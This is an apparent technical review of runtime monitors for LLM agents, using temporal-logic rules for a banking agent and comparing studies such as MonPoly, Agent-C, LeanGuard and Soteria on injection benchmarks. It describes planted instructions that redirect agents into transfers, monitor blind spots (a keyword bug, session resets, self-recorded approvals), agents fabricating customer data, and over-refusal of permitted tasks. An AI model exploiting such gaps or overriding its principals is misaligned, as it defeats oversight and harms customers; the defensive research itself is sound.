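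A guard that inspects only the transfer can't tell the two runs apart. It could refuse large amounts, but an attacker can ask for a small one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) constructs four more violations from calls that are each legitimate on their own. The agent refunds a customer before the required policy check, edits a file after an anti-money-laundering check has closed it to changes, makes a third transfer when the limit is two, or reads untrusted content and then sends a message without asking for confirmation again.

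### Order, time limits and matching data

Rules for such cases need temporal logic, which according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* has become the dominant specification language for verifying LLM agents. Kekatos and colleagues use a version called metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "First-order" means that a rule can cover every payee or every file, and "metric" means that it can set time limits. Three rules for the bank are:

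□ ∀f (delete(f) → ◆ approved(f))

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

□ ∀d (export(d) → ◆[0, 24 h] consent(d))

As in the earlier payment rule, □ means "at every moment" and ◆ means "at some time in the past". The interval after the last ◆ limits that operator to the past 24 hours. The rules allow the agent to delete a file only after someone has approved that deletion, to pay an account only if it has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the customer's records, and to export a document only if the customer consented within the last 24 hours.

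MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL, searches for violations, so an engineer gives it the negated rule. For payments this is

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

and MonPoly reports every p that fits. Kekatos and colleagues tested the consent rule on a short log they had written themselves. The customer consents at hour 0, the agent exports the document at hours 12 and 48, the customer consents again at hour 50, and the agent exports the document once more at hour 60. MonPoly reported only the export at hour 48. The same action was allowed or forbidden purely because of the time that had passed.

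The variables in a rule matter as much as its time limits. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that must check the distance before booking and may not book flights under 500 km. The paper's rules use variables to track each route separately. Otherwise, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago would also permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal, and a short distance on one route would forbid flights on every route.

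An approval may also have to expire when the agent uses it. This requires the operator S, for "since". The formula a S b means that b happened at some point and a has held ever since. A single-use approval is then

□ (transfer → (¬transfer_completed S approved))

so the agent may send money only if no transfer has gone through since the latest approval. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule of this kind for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. In the sample code, a completed balance lookup stands in for the approval. An agent can look up a balance by itself, so a bank that copied the sample would need to replace the lookup with an event that only the customer can cause. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, accept an approval only from trusted records, so a note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect.

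Whoever writes a rule must also decide whether it counts requests or completed actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third because it would bring the total to $6,000.

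### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Xiao and colleagues define the verdicts on an unfinished run in terms of all its possible continuations. A rule is permanently satisfied if every continuation satisfies it, and permanently violated if every continuation violates it. Otherwise it is still open. Applied to a single file or document, and to refunds in general, this gives:

| Rule | Run so far | Verdict |
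|---|---|---|
| Delete the file only after approval | No approval and no deletion | Open |
| Delete the file only after approval | The customer approves the deletion | Satisfied |
| Delete the file only after approval | The agent deletes the file without approval | Violated |
| Export the document only within 24 hours of consent | Consent, then an export an hour later | Open |
| Confirm every refund to the customer | A refund, but no confirmation yet | Open |
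| Confirm every refund to the customer | A refund and no confirmation, and the run is over | Violated |

The approval permanently satisfies the deletion rule for that file, because every later deletion will have an approval before it. The consent rule can still be violated, because consent expires.

The refund rule looks forward:

□ (refund → ◇ confirmed)

The hollow diamond means "now or at some later moment". An unfinished run cannot permanently violate this rule, because the agent might still send the confirmation. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore waits until the run is over to check such rules. Xiao and colleagues split the open verdict in two, depending on whether the run would satisfy the rule if it stopped now. After an unconfirmed refund, the run would not satisfy the rule, so the monitor can remind the agent of the missing confirmation. Anand and colleagues call this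 kind of outstanding requirement an open duty.

A deadline makes the rule easier to monitor. If the confirmation must follow within ten minutes, the monitor can report a violation as soon as ten minutes pass without one. Rules that depend only on what has already happened, like the three for the bank, are easier still, because the monitor can check before each call whether the call would break them.

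Another way to check duties early is to examine the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its whole plan as a restricted Python program. Before the agent uses any tool, a model checker searches the possible paths through the program for one that breaks a rule, such as a path that opens an incident ticket and never closes it. This works only if the agent commits to a plan in advance, and it can reject some safe plans because the check simplifies loops. Rules that depend on values the tools return can be checked only when the program runs.

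### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues wanted to know how well a few reusable rules would work on attacks that other researchers had recorded. *Maris* (2025) had run MonPoly inside an agent system to enforce privacy rules, but according to Kekatos and colleagues, it was tested only on three purpose-built applications with 20 synthetic queries each.

They wrote five rules, each requiring earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating or configuring a device. A program assigned each tool to a class by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in its name, and recognized approvals by words such as "confirm" or "consent". The researchers then replayed three public collections of recorded runs through the monitor. Because no agent was running, the study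 measured which runs the monitor flags, not how an agent behaves when a monitor stops it.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, runs with GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, chains of individually harmless calls that lead to harm | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the collection |
| R-Judge, agent records labelled safe or unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

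On STAC, the researchers' own program and two other monitors flagged the same number of chains as MonPoly. The algorithm of one of those two monitors, VeriMon, has a machine-checked proof. Faulty monitoring software is therefore unlikely to have caused the misses. The 136 missed chains ended in actions outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is still early enough for a monitor that checks calls before they run. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%. However, an early alarm may be unrelated to the attack. If a customer asks the agent to send an email and a planted instruction later makes it transfer money, an alarm about the email also counts as an early warning.

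The results varied greatly by type of task. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where moving money is both risky and routine, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. On the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

Matching tools by keyword also caused errors. One of the keywords for approvals was originally "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". Whenever an agent invited someone to the messaging service Slack, the monitor recorded an approval and raised no more alarms for the rest of the run. The temporal logic was correct, but its predicate for approvals also matched Slack invitations. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the predicate, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

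### Why the rules only recognized types of action

On AgentDojo, the ◆ in the five rules had no effect. None of the 6,899 runs contains an approval, so ◆ approved is always false, and the rule "delete only after approval" reports every deletion. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. None of the three collections contains clock times, so a rule with a 24-hour limit can't be checked on them.

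The approvals are missing from AgentDojo because each run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user has no chance to approve anything the agent later proposes. STAC's users send more than one message, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain a clear permission before the harmful step.

Approvals aren't generally hard to record. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before changing data, Kekatos and colleagues found an approval before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%). But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so researchers can't use it to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch. A dataset combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would allow a fair test.

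The rule as the researchers ran it on STAC was also looser than the formula. The formula ties each approval to an object, but the events in the log included only the chain's number. An approval to delete one file would have covered every later deletion, and even a payment, in the same chain. This hardly affected the results because the data contained so few approvals, but it would matter at a bank, where customers approve things all day.

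The 70.1% therefore measures how many attacks involve a risky type of action that the program can recognize by name, and it is little evidence for or against temporal logic.

### Rules about where a value came from

AgentDojo does record account numbers, so Kekatos and colleagues could test the rule that allows payments only to known payees. They compared it with the generic rule for moving money, which on this data flags every payment. They also tried a similar rule for emails, which flags a message only if the recipient hasn't appeared in the user's contacts or other structured records. With GPT-4o the results were:

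| Tasks | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office | Any export of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Compared with the generic rule, the payee rule reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of the 25 harmless banking runs (44.0% to 24.0%), but it missed 53 more of the 576 successful attacks. The reduction is only five runs, but results across all the models in AgentDojo give stronger evidence. In 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 alarms. It couldn't have added any, because it flags only payments that the generic rule also flags.

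Some false alarms will remain however carefully the bank writes this rule. The first payment to a new plumber looks like a payment to an attacker, since neither account is in the records. The rule can also miss an attack that changes only the amount of a payment to a known payee. Changing two rules does little to reduce false alarms if the others still fire. Kekatos and colleagues put both new rules into the full set of five and counted alarms across all four of AgentDojo's groups of tasks. The share of harmless runs with at least one alarm fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%.

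An attacker may be able to write into the history that a monitor relies on. Requiring the payee to come from the agent's own lookup closed the gap that Kekatos and colleagues tested.

Amazon's documentation contains a similar rule that permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned in the same session within the last hour. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules can check only events from the same session and the previous 24 hours. If a customer consents to an export in the morning and returns in a new session after lunch, the rule can't check for the earlier consent. The calling program also chooses the session number, so it can reset a limit on the number of transfers by starting a new session. To enforce a limit across a customer's whole day, the bank needs to keep a count in its own payment system.

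Rules about origin can apply to answers as well as payments. Elkoussy and Perez state one for an agent that answers questions about program code:

∀e ∈ ent(a), e ∈ out(τ)

Here ent(a) is the set of names, file paths and numbers in the answer a, and out(τ) is the set of those that tools returned during the run τ. The rule catches an agent that answers from memory, but not one that looks up the right page and then quotes the overdraft fee as the overdraft limit, because both numbers are on the page.

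### What the trace has to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that an application should record for every event. For a payment of 480 euros to Anna's plumber, they might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 14:05 on 3 March |
| actor | The assistant, acting for Anna |
| tool | send_money |
| action | Payment |
| object | The plumber's invoice |
| recipient | The plumber's account number |
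| source | A lookup of Anna's past payments |
| approval_id | The number of Anna's confirmation |
| session_id | The number of this conversation |
| state_before | A balance of 2,100 euros |
| state_after | A balance of 1,620 euros |
| trust_domain | The bank's own records |

The three collections record the tool and the action, and in some runs the object or the recipient. None records a clock time, an approval number, a session number, the state before and after, or the trust domain. An application knows all of these when it calls a tool, so recording them is easy. But the approval field stays empty if the customer never gets a chance to approve anything, so the bank has to include an approval step in the conversation as well as a field in the log.

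### Choosing a logic

MFOTL isn't the only option. AWS created Dogwood, the language for AgentCore's temporal rules, on top of Cedar, an earlier language whose rules consider one request at a time. Xiao and colleagues use linear temporal logic on finite traces, which assumes that every run ends at some point. The three differ in what their users can express:

| | MFOTL in MonPoly | Dogwood on AgentCore | Xiao and colleagues' logic |
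|---|---|---|---|
| Matching values across events | Yes | Yes | Only inside predicates |
| Time limits | Yes | Up to 24 hours, in one session | Outside the formal model |
| Duties to fulfil later | Yes, in formulas that MonPoly accepts | Not yet | Yes |

For the bank's payments, matching values is the most important of these. In Xiao and colleagues' logic, a programmer has to put the comparison of account numbers inside a predicate, much as the condition "some other employee" has to go inside HasIndependentApproval in ESL. MFOTL keeps the comparison in the rule, where an auditor can read it.

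More expressive languages have drawbacks. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) notes that MonPoly sometimes rejects a formula as impossible to monitor, and that the reason can be hard to find. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's temporal rules lose the automated analysis that Cedar offers. A bank therefore can't use Cedar's tools to look for contradictions among those rules.

Some rules can't be expressed in MFOTL. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that no single first-order formula can express reachability in networks of any size, which matters for a robot that must always have a way out of a building. A bank has the same problem if it must not pay any company that a sanctioned person owns through a chain of other companies. A formula can cover chains up to a fixed length, such as ten companies, but not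 chains of arbitrary length. The simplest remedy is to compute the ownership chain in ordinary code and give the monitor the result as a predicate.

### Temporal contracts

Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract between an assumption A about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee G about the agent. A run complies if it satisfies A → G. For example, the assumption might be that the bank's policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If a refund exceeds the limit, the monitor can report whether the agent broke its guarantee or the policy service failed to supply valid data, whereas a monitor checking a plain temporal rule would report only the violation.

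While the agent runs, fixed code tests the tool's name, arguments and results without using an LLM, and keeps counters for rules such as "at most two transfers". On the benchmarks, a check typically took less than a millisecond, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds that Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks need to translate and test an answer.

The clearest results come from SOPBench, which tests whether customer-service agents follow written procedures in seven domains, including a bank and a library. Here the monitor did stop calls while an agent was working. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025:

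| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal contracts | 90% | 98% |

With the procedure in its prompt, the agent respected most prohibitions but refused many permitted tasks, and it refused more as the procedures grew longer. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's safety score fell from 94% to 45%, while the contracts still reached 98%. A newer model might follow a long procedure better.

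SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured lists of conditions, which favoured the contracts because Xiao and colleagues had little ambiguous language to translate. Even so, when they replayed recorded runs from 23 models, the contracts caught only about three quarters of the unsafe runs. Correcting the most influential predicate raised detection by 0.3 percentage points, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to violations that no contract covered.

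On AgentDojo, the contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models and wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate work. That 0.8% isn't comparable to the payee rule's 24.0% of harmless runs, because Xiao and colleagues took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own solutions to each task, which a bank wouldn't have. If a customer wanted to pay a new plumber, the plumber's account would be in the benchmark's solution but not in the bank's records.

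The two studies also differ on R-Judge. Kekatos and colleagues say their result was 23.6% because most of the harm in the collection lies in the meaning of a text, such as misinformation, unsafe advice or a leak of private information. They conclude that R-Judge shows a limit of monitors that check only the structure of a run. Xiao and colleagues detected 87.0% of the same unsafe records, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct. They built their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risk types, and their predicates can also search text for patterns.

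The 23.6% is therefore a limit of the five generic rules, not of monitoring in general. But rules written from a benchmark's own list of risks may do less well on unlisted risks. Testing the rules on records from a different source would show how much of the gain carries over.

Contracts can also uncover faults that a test of the final result misses. Xiao and colleagues checked runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which the agent had reached the correct final state. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain. When runs that broke any rule counted as failures, the figure fell to 0% in all three domains. Nearly all of the drop came from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. A bank that uses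 such a score to choose a model should first check which rules the model breaks and whether they matter.

### Several monitors for one agent

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a program that combines different kinds of monitors instead of committing to a single logic. AgenticRV gives each monitor its own selection of events, converts the different verdicts into a common form, and combines them. A temporal monitor can then check approvals while an ordinary program checks the text of an outgoing report, and neither has to handle the other's rules.

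Ferrando tested this on an agent that responds to security incidents. The temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair, and forbade reports that the application had marked as secret. The content monitor checked each report's destination and searched its text for a secret key. Ferrando wrote seven sequences of actions with 6 unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. Each monitor alone let through two unsafe requests. Together they stopped all six and blocked no safe requests. Because the cases were few and all written for the test, the experiment shows that the monitors can work together but not how often they would catch real attacks.

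For any choice of logic, Ferrando gives an exact condition for whether a monitor receives enough information. Let τ and τ′ be two histories, obs(τ) what the monitor receives of τ, and b(τ) the correct verdict. Then for all such pairs the following must hold:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

A monitor cannot judge two histories correctly if they look the same to it but need different verdicts. In a second experiment, an agent had approval to report on incident A and then tried to send a report on incident B. The monitor blocked the report when the events included incident numbers, but let it through when they didn't. When Ferrando withheld the approvals from the monitor instead of the incident numbers, it blocked both of the legitimate reports.

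Filtering events can also change the effect of a time limit. Ferrando's temporal monitor measures time in steps, and an approval counts as recent for six steps. If an engineer filters out routine diagnostic events, fewer steps separate an approval from a repair, so an approval that would have expired can still count as recent under the same rule. A limit in hours avoids this problem if the events have reliable timestamps.

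## What to do when a check fails

Suppose the bank's monitor finds that a payment is about to go to an account the customer never approved. A verdict alone doesn't stop the payment, and stopping it doesn't get the plumber paid. The bank can respond in five ways:

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log the violation and continue | The rule is new or often wrong, or the action is easy to undo | The harm still happens |
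| Return the broken rule to the agent and let it try again | The agent can fix the problem, for instance by looking up the order first | The agent may repeat the same call |
| Restrict what the model can generate | The bank runs the model itself and can state the rule in terms of tool calls | Most commercial models don't give enough access |
| Block the call | The harm is hard to undo and the rule is reliable | Legitimate requests fail when the rule is wrong |
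| Ask a person | The decision depends on something only the customer or an employee knows | It is slow, and people who get too many questions may stop reading them |

A rule's false alarm rate limits which responses are practical. If a bank blocked every call that the generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues flag, nearly a third of ordinary requests could fail, while logging the same false alarms would only take up a reviewer's time. A bank can therefore log a new rule's alarms first and start blocking once it knows how often the rule is wrong. It can also combine responses, for example by blocking a payment, telling the agent why, and, if the second attempt also fails, asking the customer.

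### Writing the response into the rule

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which every rule has a trigger, a set of predicates and a response. In one of the paper's rules, the trigger is a transfer, the predicate is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. When a customer tells the agent to send Bob $100, the program tests the predicate before the money moves. The transfer goes ahead if Bob is the customer's son, but if he is a new colleague, the agent waits for the customer's decision. The other possible responses are to end the task, to carry out a fixed action such as slowing a car down, and to have the LLM reconsider its plan given the violation.

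On a benchmark for household robots, the rules cut completion of dangerous instructions to zero in all ten hazard categories and lowered completion of safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in their benchmarks, and one rule about pouring liquids covers 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks. The rules would probably miss hazards outside those descriptions more often.

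The researchers also gave dangerous instructions to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). The paper reports a figure of over 90%, which matches these counts only if two categories are excluded. In those categories, the agent's programs lacked the flaw it had been told to include. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs as a user would, they judged 58 harmless.

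Evaluating the rules took one to three milliseconds, in tasks that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is the only model named in the paper. It wrote rules in a separate experiment, and one of those rules banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

### Discarding a forbidden call as the model writes it

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, so there is always an alternative to the most likely one. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use this in a system called Agent-C. One of their rules for an online shop requires the agent to look up the customer by email before it opens an order, and the customer it finds must be the order's owner. As the model writes a tool call, Agent-C does the following:

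1. It makes the model follow the format of a tool call, with a tool name and arguments of the right type.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace and reads any data the rules need, such as the order's owner, from the shop's database.
3. It uses a solver to find out whether the extended trace can still satisfy every rule.
4. If not, it deletes the tokens back to the tool's name, makes the same mistake less likely, and lets the model continue from there.

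Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so with closed models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. On retail tasks with the open model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of tasks within the policy with token-level control and 36.5% with repeated prompting.

Kamath and colleagues tested models from 2025 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench:

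| Model and tasks | Runs within policy, unguarded | Tasks completed within policy, unguarded | Tasks completed within policy, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

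With Agent-C, every run stayed within the policy, as expected from its design, because Agent-C never sends a call that breaks its formulas. This result doesn't show that the formulas capture the whole policy. The gains in completed tasks are large for Qwen3 but small for the two stronger models, and Claude's 1.5-point gain on airline tasks could be due to chance. The evidence of protection against malicious customers is more convincing, since Claude carried out 5 of 17 harmful retail requests without Agent-C and none with it.

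Kamath and colleagues prove that a run that has complied so far can still comply after any call Agent-C allows. This doesn't ensure that the agent fulfils open duties, such as closing every file it opens. If a run ends with such a duty outstanding, Agent-C marks it as ending in an error, and the theorem about complete runs excludes it. The researchers also added a tool for recording that the customer has confirmed an action. If the agent can call this tool freely, it can record a confirmation that never happened.

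### Telling the agent what was wrong

LeanGuard, which Sankar and colleagues built, takes approvals out of the agent's hands. An approval counts once, for one exact action, and only while the data behind the decision stays the same. The system admits a call under this condition:

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ) ∧ no errors

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permission applies, every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies. If a bank forbids payments from frozen accounts and the account's status doesn't load, a carelessly written program might let the payment through because it found no freeze. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call. A proof in Lean shows that the program applies exactly these three conditions for every possible history.

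Sankar and colleagues ran five 2026 Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench. In 28 of 1,390 runs, the unguarded agents changed data in ways the policy forbids. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call went through. When a denial told the agent only that the call had not run, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, or about 53 tasks. When the denial included the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", success was 70.9%, not significantly different from either other result.

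Feedback also made agents less likely to repeat a blocked call. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to only 9.1%. Agents could not have fixed many of the rest, for example because the customer wanted something the policy forbids.

LeanGuard can also search for a permitted call close to the denied one. Of 1,613 denials by the policy, 252 were due to the value of an argument, and for 88 of these LeanGuard found a permitted alternative and proved that it complies. Most of these repairs changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method. The search took a median of two milliseconds, but it ran only after the conversations were over, so nobody knows yet how agents or customers would respond to the suggestions.

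Sankar and colleagues also tested a strict policy on a second benchmark, DTap, allowing agents to read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom was the only domain where the policy had almost no effect on legitimate tasks, which rarely require a change to data there. LeanGuard also does not check the agent's replies. In customer service and travel, attacks whose harm lies in the text still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded runs, compared with 41.0% without a guard.

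### Planning a way around the block

An agent that is blocked halfway through a task may have no good way to continue. If it has cancelled a customer's old flight and a rule then stops it from booking the new one, the customer has no flight. To prevent this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent acts, as CaMeLoT does.

In Soteria, an LLM writes the plan as a graph of steps, with conditions that determine which step comes next. To cancel a reservation, a plan might look up the booking, calculate its age, and cancel it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The airline's policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't flown part of the trip. Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, finds that this plan allows a cancellation without that check, and the LLM has to repair the plan before the agent uses any tool. Dafny also verifies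 that every tool receives valid inputs and that the plan can't get stuck partway.

The agent may still depart from the plan, and sometimes Dafny can't verify the whole plan within the permitted number of attempts. A second program therefore checks each call against the rules as the agent makes it. When the program blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan so that it can look for another branch.

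In tests with four LLMs on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, no run broke a rule, while the best rival method reached 93% conformance. Task success was on average 1.7 times that of the best rival. He and colleagues note that earlier research found planning alone to improve agents' results, so part of the gain may come from having a plan rather than proving it correct.

### Correcting the reasoning before the action

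Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer or call a tool. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks this reasoning while the model is still writing it. At regular intervals, the program starts a copy of the model to extract the facts that the checks need, such as the moves so far in a maze. The original keeps writing in the meantime, so a run without errors takes hardly any longer. Only tool calls that change data have to wait for the result of the check. If a check fails, the program deletes what the model has written since the copy started, inserts the feedback and lets the model continue from there. After five unsuccessful corrections, it returns "No solution".

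On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, run without a simulated customer, Qwen3-30B completed 32% alone and 87% with interwhen, the largest gain of the five systems. The telecom policy is largely a procedure for the agent to follow, so the feedback probably guides its next step as well as protecting against violations.

A check in interwhen returns "unknown" when it can't find the facts it needs, and Bhat and colleagues count a run as compliant as long as no check returns "false". A run that broke a rule can therefore count as compliant if the copy missed a fact.

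### What each guarantee assumes

All five systems depend on assumptions that their software can't fully test:

| System | What it ensures | Assumption about the policy | Assumption about the state | Assumption about the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A rule's response runs whenever its trigger and predicates apply (no proof) | The authors' rules and code are right | The code receives the information it needs | Every risky action sets off a trigger |
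| Agent-C | Each call leaves a way to satisfy the formulas | The formulas match the policy | No other process changes it | The functions that read the tools' data are right |
| LeanGuard | Each admitted call satisfies the Lean policy | Reviewers found the errors in the LLM's draft | The connecting software reports it faithfully | Every call with consequences goes through the monitor |
| Soteria | No call breaks a formula | Reviewers checked the formulas against each clause | The tools' results describe it correctly | They behave as their descriptions promise; if a result contradicts its description, the run ends |
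| interwhen | Each answer passes every check that had enough facts | The generated checks match the policy | The LLM extracts the facts correctly | The program can hold back every call that changes data |

The policy column matters most because translations into logic can be valid and still wrong. If the bank's engineers forget the rule about second approvals, all five systems will let a payment through without a second approval.

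### Measuring safe success

Preventing violations is only half of what the bank wants, because customers also need their tasks done. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, combine the two in the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. For n tasks it is

SSR = (1/n) · Σ Cᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ)

where Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i correctly and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if it broke any rule along the way.

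Suppose an unguarded agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 80, so its success rate is 80% and its safe success rate is 60%. The bank adds a monitor that prevents all 20 violations but also wrongly blocks 5 of the 60 compliant tasks. If the agent gives up after every block, its safe success rate falls to 55%. If it finds a permitted way to complete 12 of the 20 tasks where it had broken a rule, the rate rises to 67%, although the monitor's detection rate is 100% in both cases.

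### The verifier tax

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study by Sah and colleagues in which a verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. The study tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B from 2025 and GLM-4-9B from 2024, on τ-bench. In the guarded version, the same LLM planned each step, proposed an action and judged whether the action followed the policy. It could try again after a rejection, but after three rejections in a row, the program carried out the last proposal anyway.

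| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Adding the verifier left the rate of safe success unchanged or raised it slightly, but the rate was already close to zero without it. These results therefore don't show that blocking ruins tasks. The clearest drawback was that agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the verifier.

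The 94% comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and it conflicts with other numbers for the same setting. A separate program that audited the finished runs found invented or unsupported data, such as made-up customer details, in 93.7% of that model's retail runs. In one case the customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's system accepted it. Sah and colleagues mention only three safety rejections in this setting, so the verifier can't have stopped 94% of the violations that the audit counted.

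A possible reason is that the verifier is instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs such a search to establish who the customer is. The rule makes sense for ordering the steps, but it also lets the agent search for a customer it has made up. This gap explains the low safe success rate at least as well as Sah and colleagues' conclusion that agents can't recover from a block, especially since runs in which the verifier rejected something succeeded almost as often as runs without any error (18.7% against 21.3%). The researchers propose a program that would close the gap by rejecting any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result, much like the payee rule for banking agents. For a customer search, the program would also have to accept details that the customer has given.

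### Why Agent-C's results look so different

Agent-C's "utility" counts only tasks that the agent completes within the policy, so it is the same as the safe success rate. On the same retail tasks, this rate was between 42% and 80% with Agent-C and at most 4.4% in Sah and colleagues' study.

Much of this gap existed before anyone added a guard. Unguarded agents reached between 11% and 77% in Kamath and colleagues' retail tests, but at most 2.6% in Sah and colleagues' study. Newer models explain part of the difference, but model size doesn't, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both of Sah and colleagues' models. The studies also used different simulated customers (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one and a 7-billion-parameter model in the other) and different definitions of a violation. Kamath and colleagues checked runs against their formal policy, while Sah and colleagues' audit also counted any identifier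 without a source.

The guards also differ. Agent-C reads the shop's database and uses a solver, so it can establish who owns an order, while the LLM verifier works from text. Agent-C also never lets the last attempt through by default. This difference had little effect here because only 28 of the 1,980 guarded runs had three rejections in a row.

Testing both guards on the same model, with the same customers and audit, would separate these causes. For now, the two studies don't contradict each other, because a precise check with access to the right data can raise the safe success rate, while an LLM that checks its own proposals may add cost with little benefit.

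### Gates without the evidence they need

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with up to three gates added: one checked the evidence before the agent changed any data, one had the agent correct a rejected change, and one ended the run and handed it to a person. In 11.1% of runs without gates, agents changed data they should have left alone (19.3% for airline tasks and 0.8% for retail tasks). The gates did not significantly reduce this rate.

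The likely cause is the conversation summary that the gates received. In the runs that Im traced, it left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the gates rejected valid requests. This explains the wrong rejections better than it explains why forbidden changes still went through.

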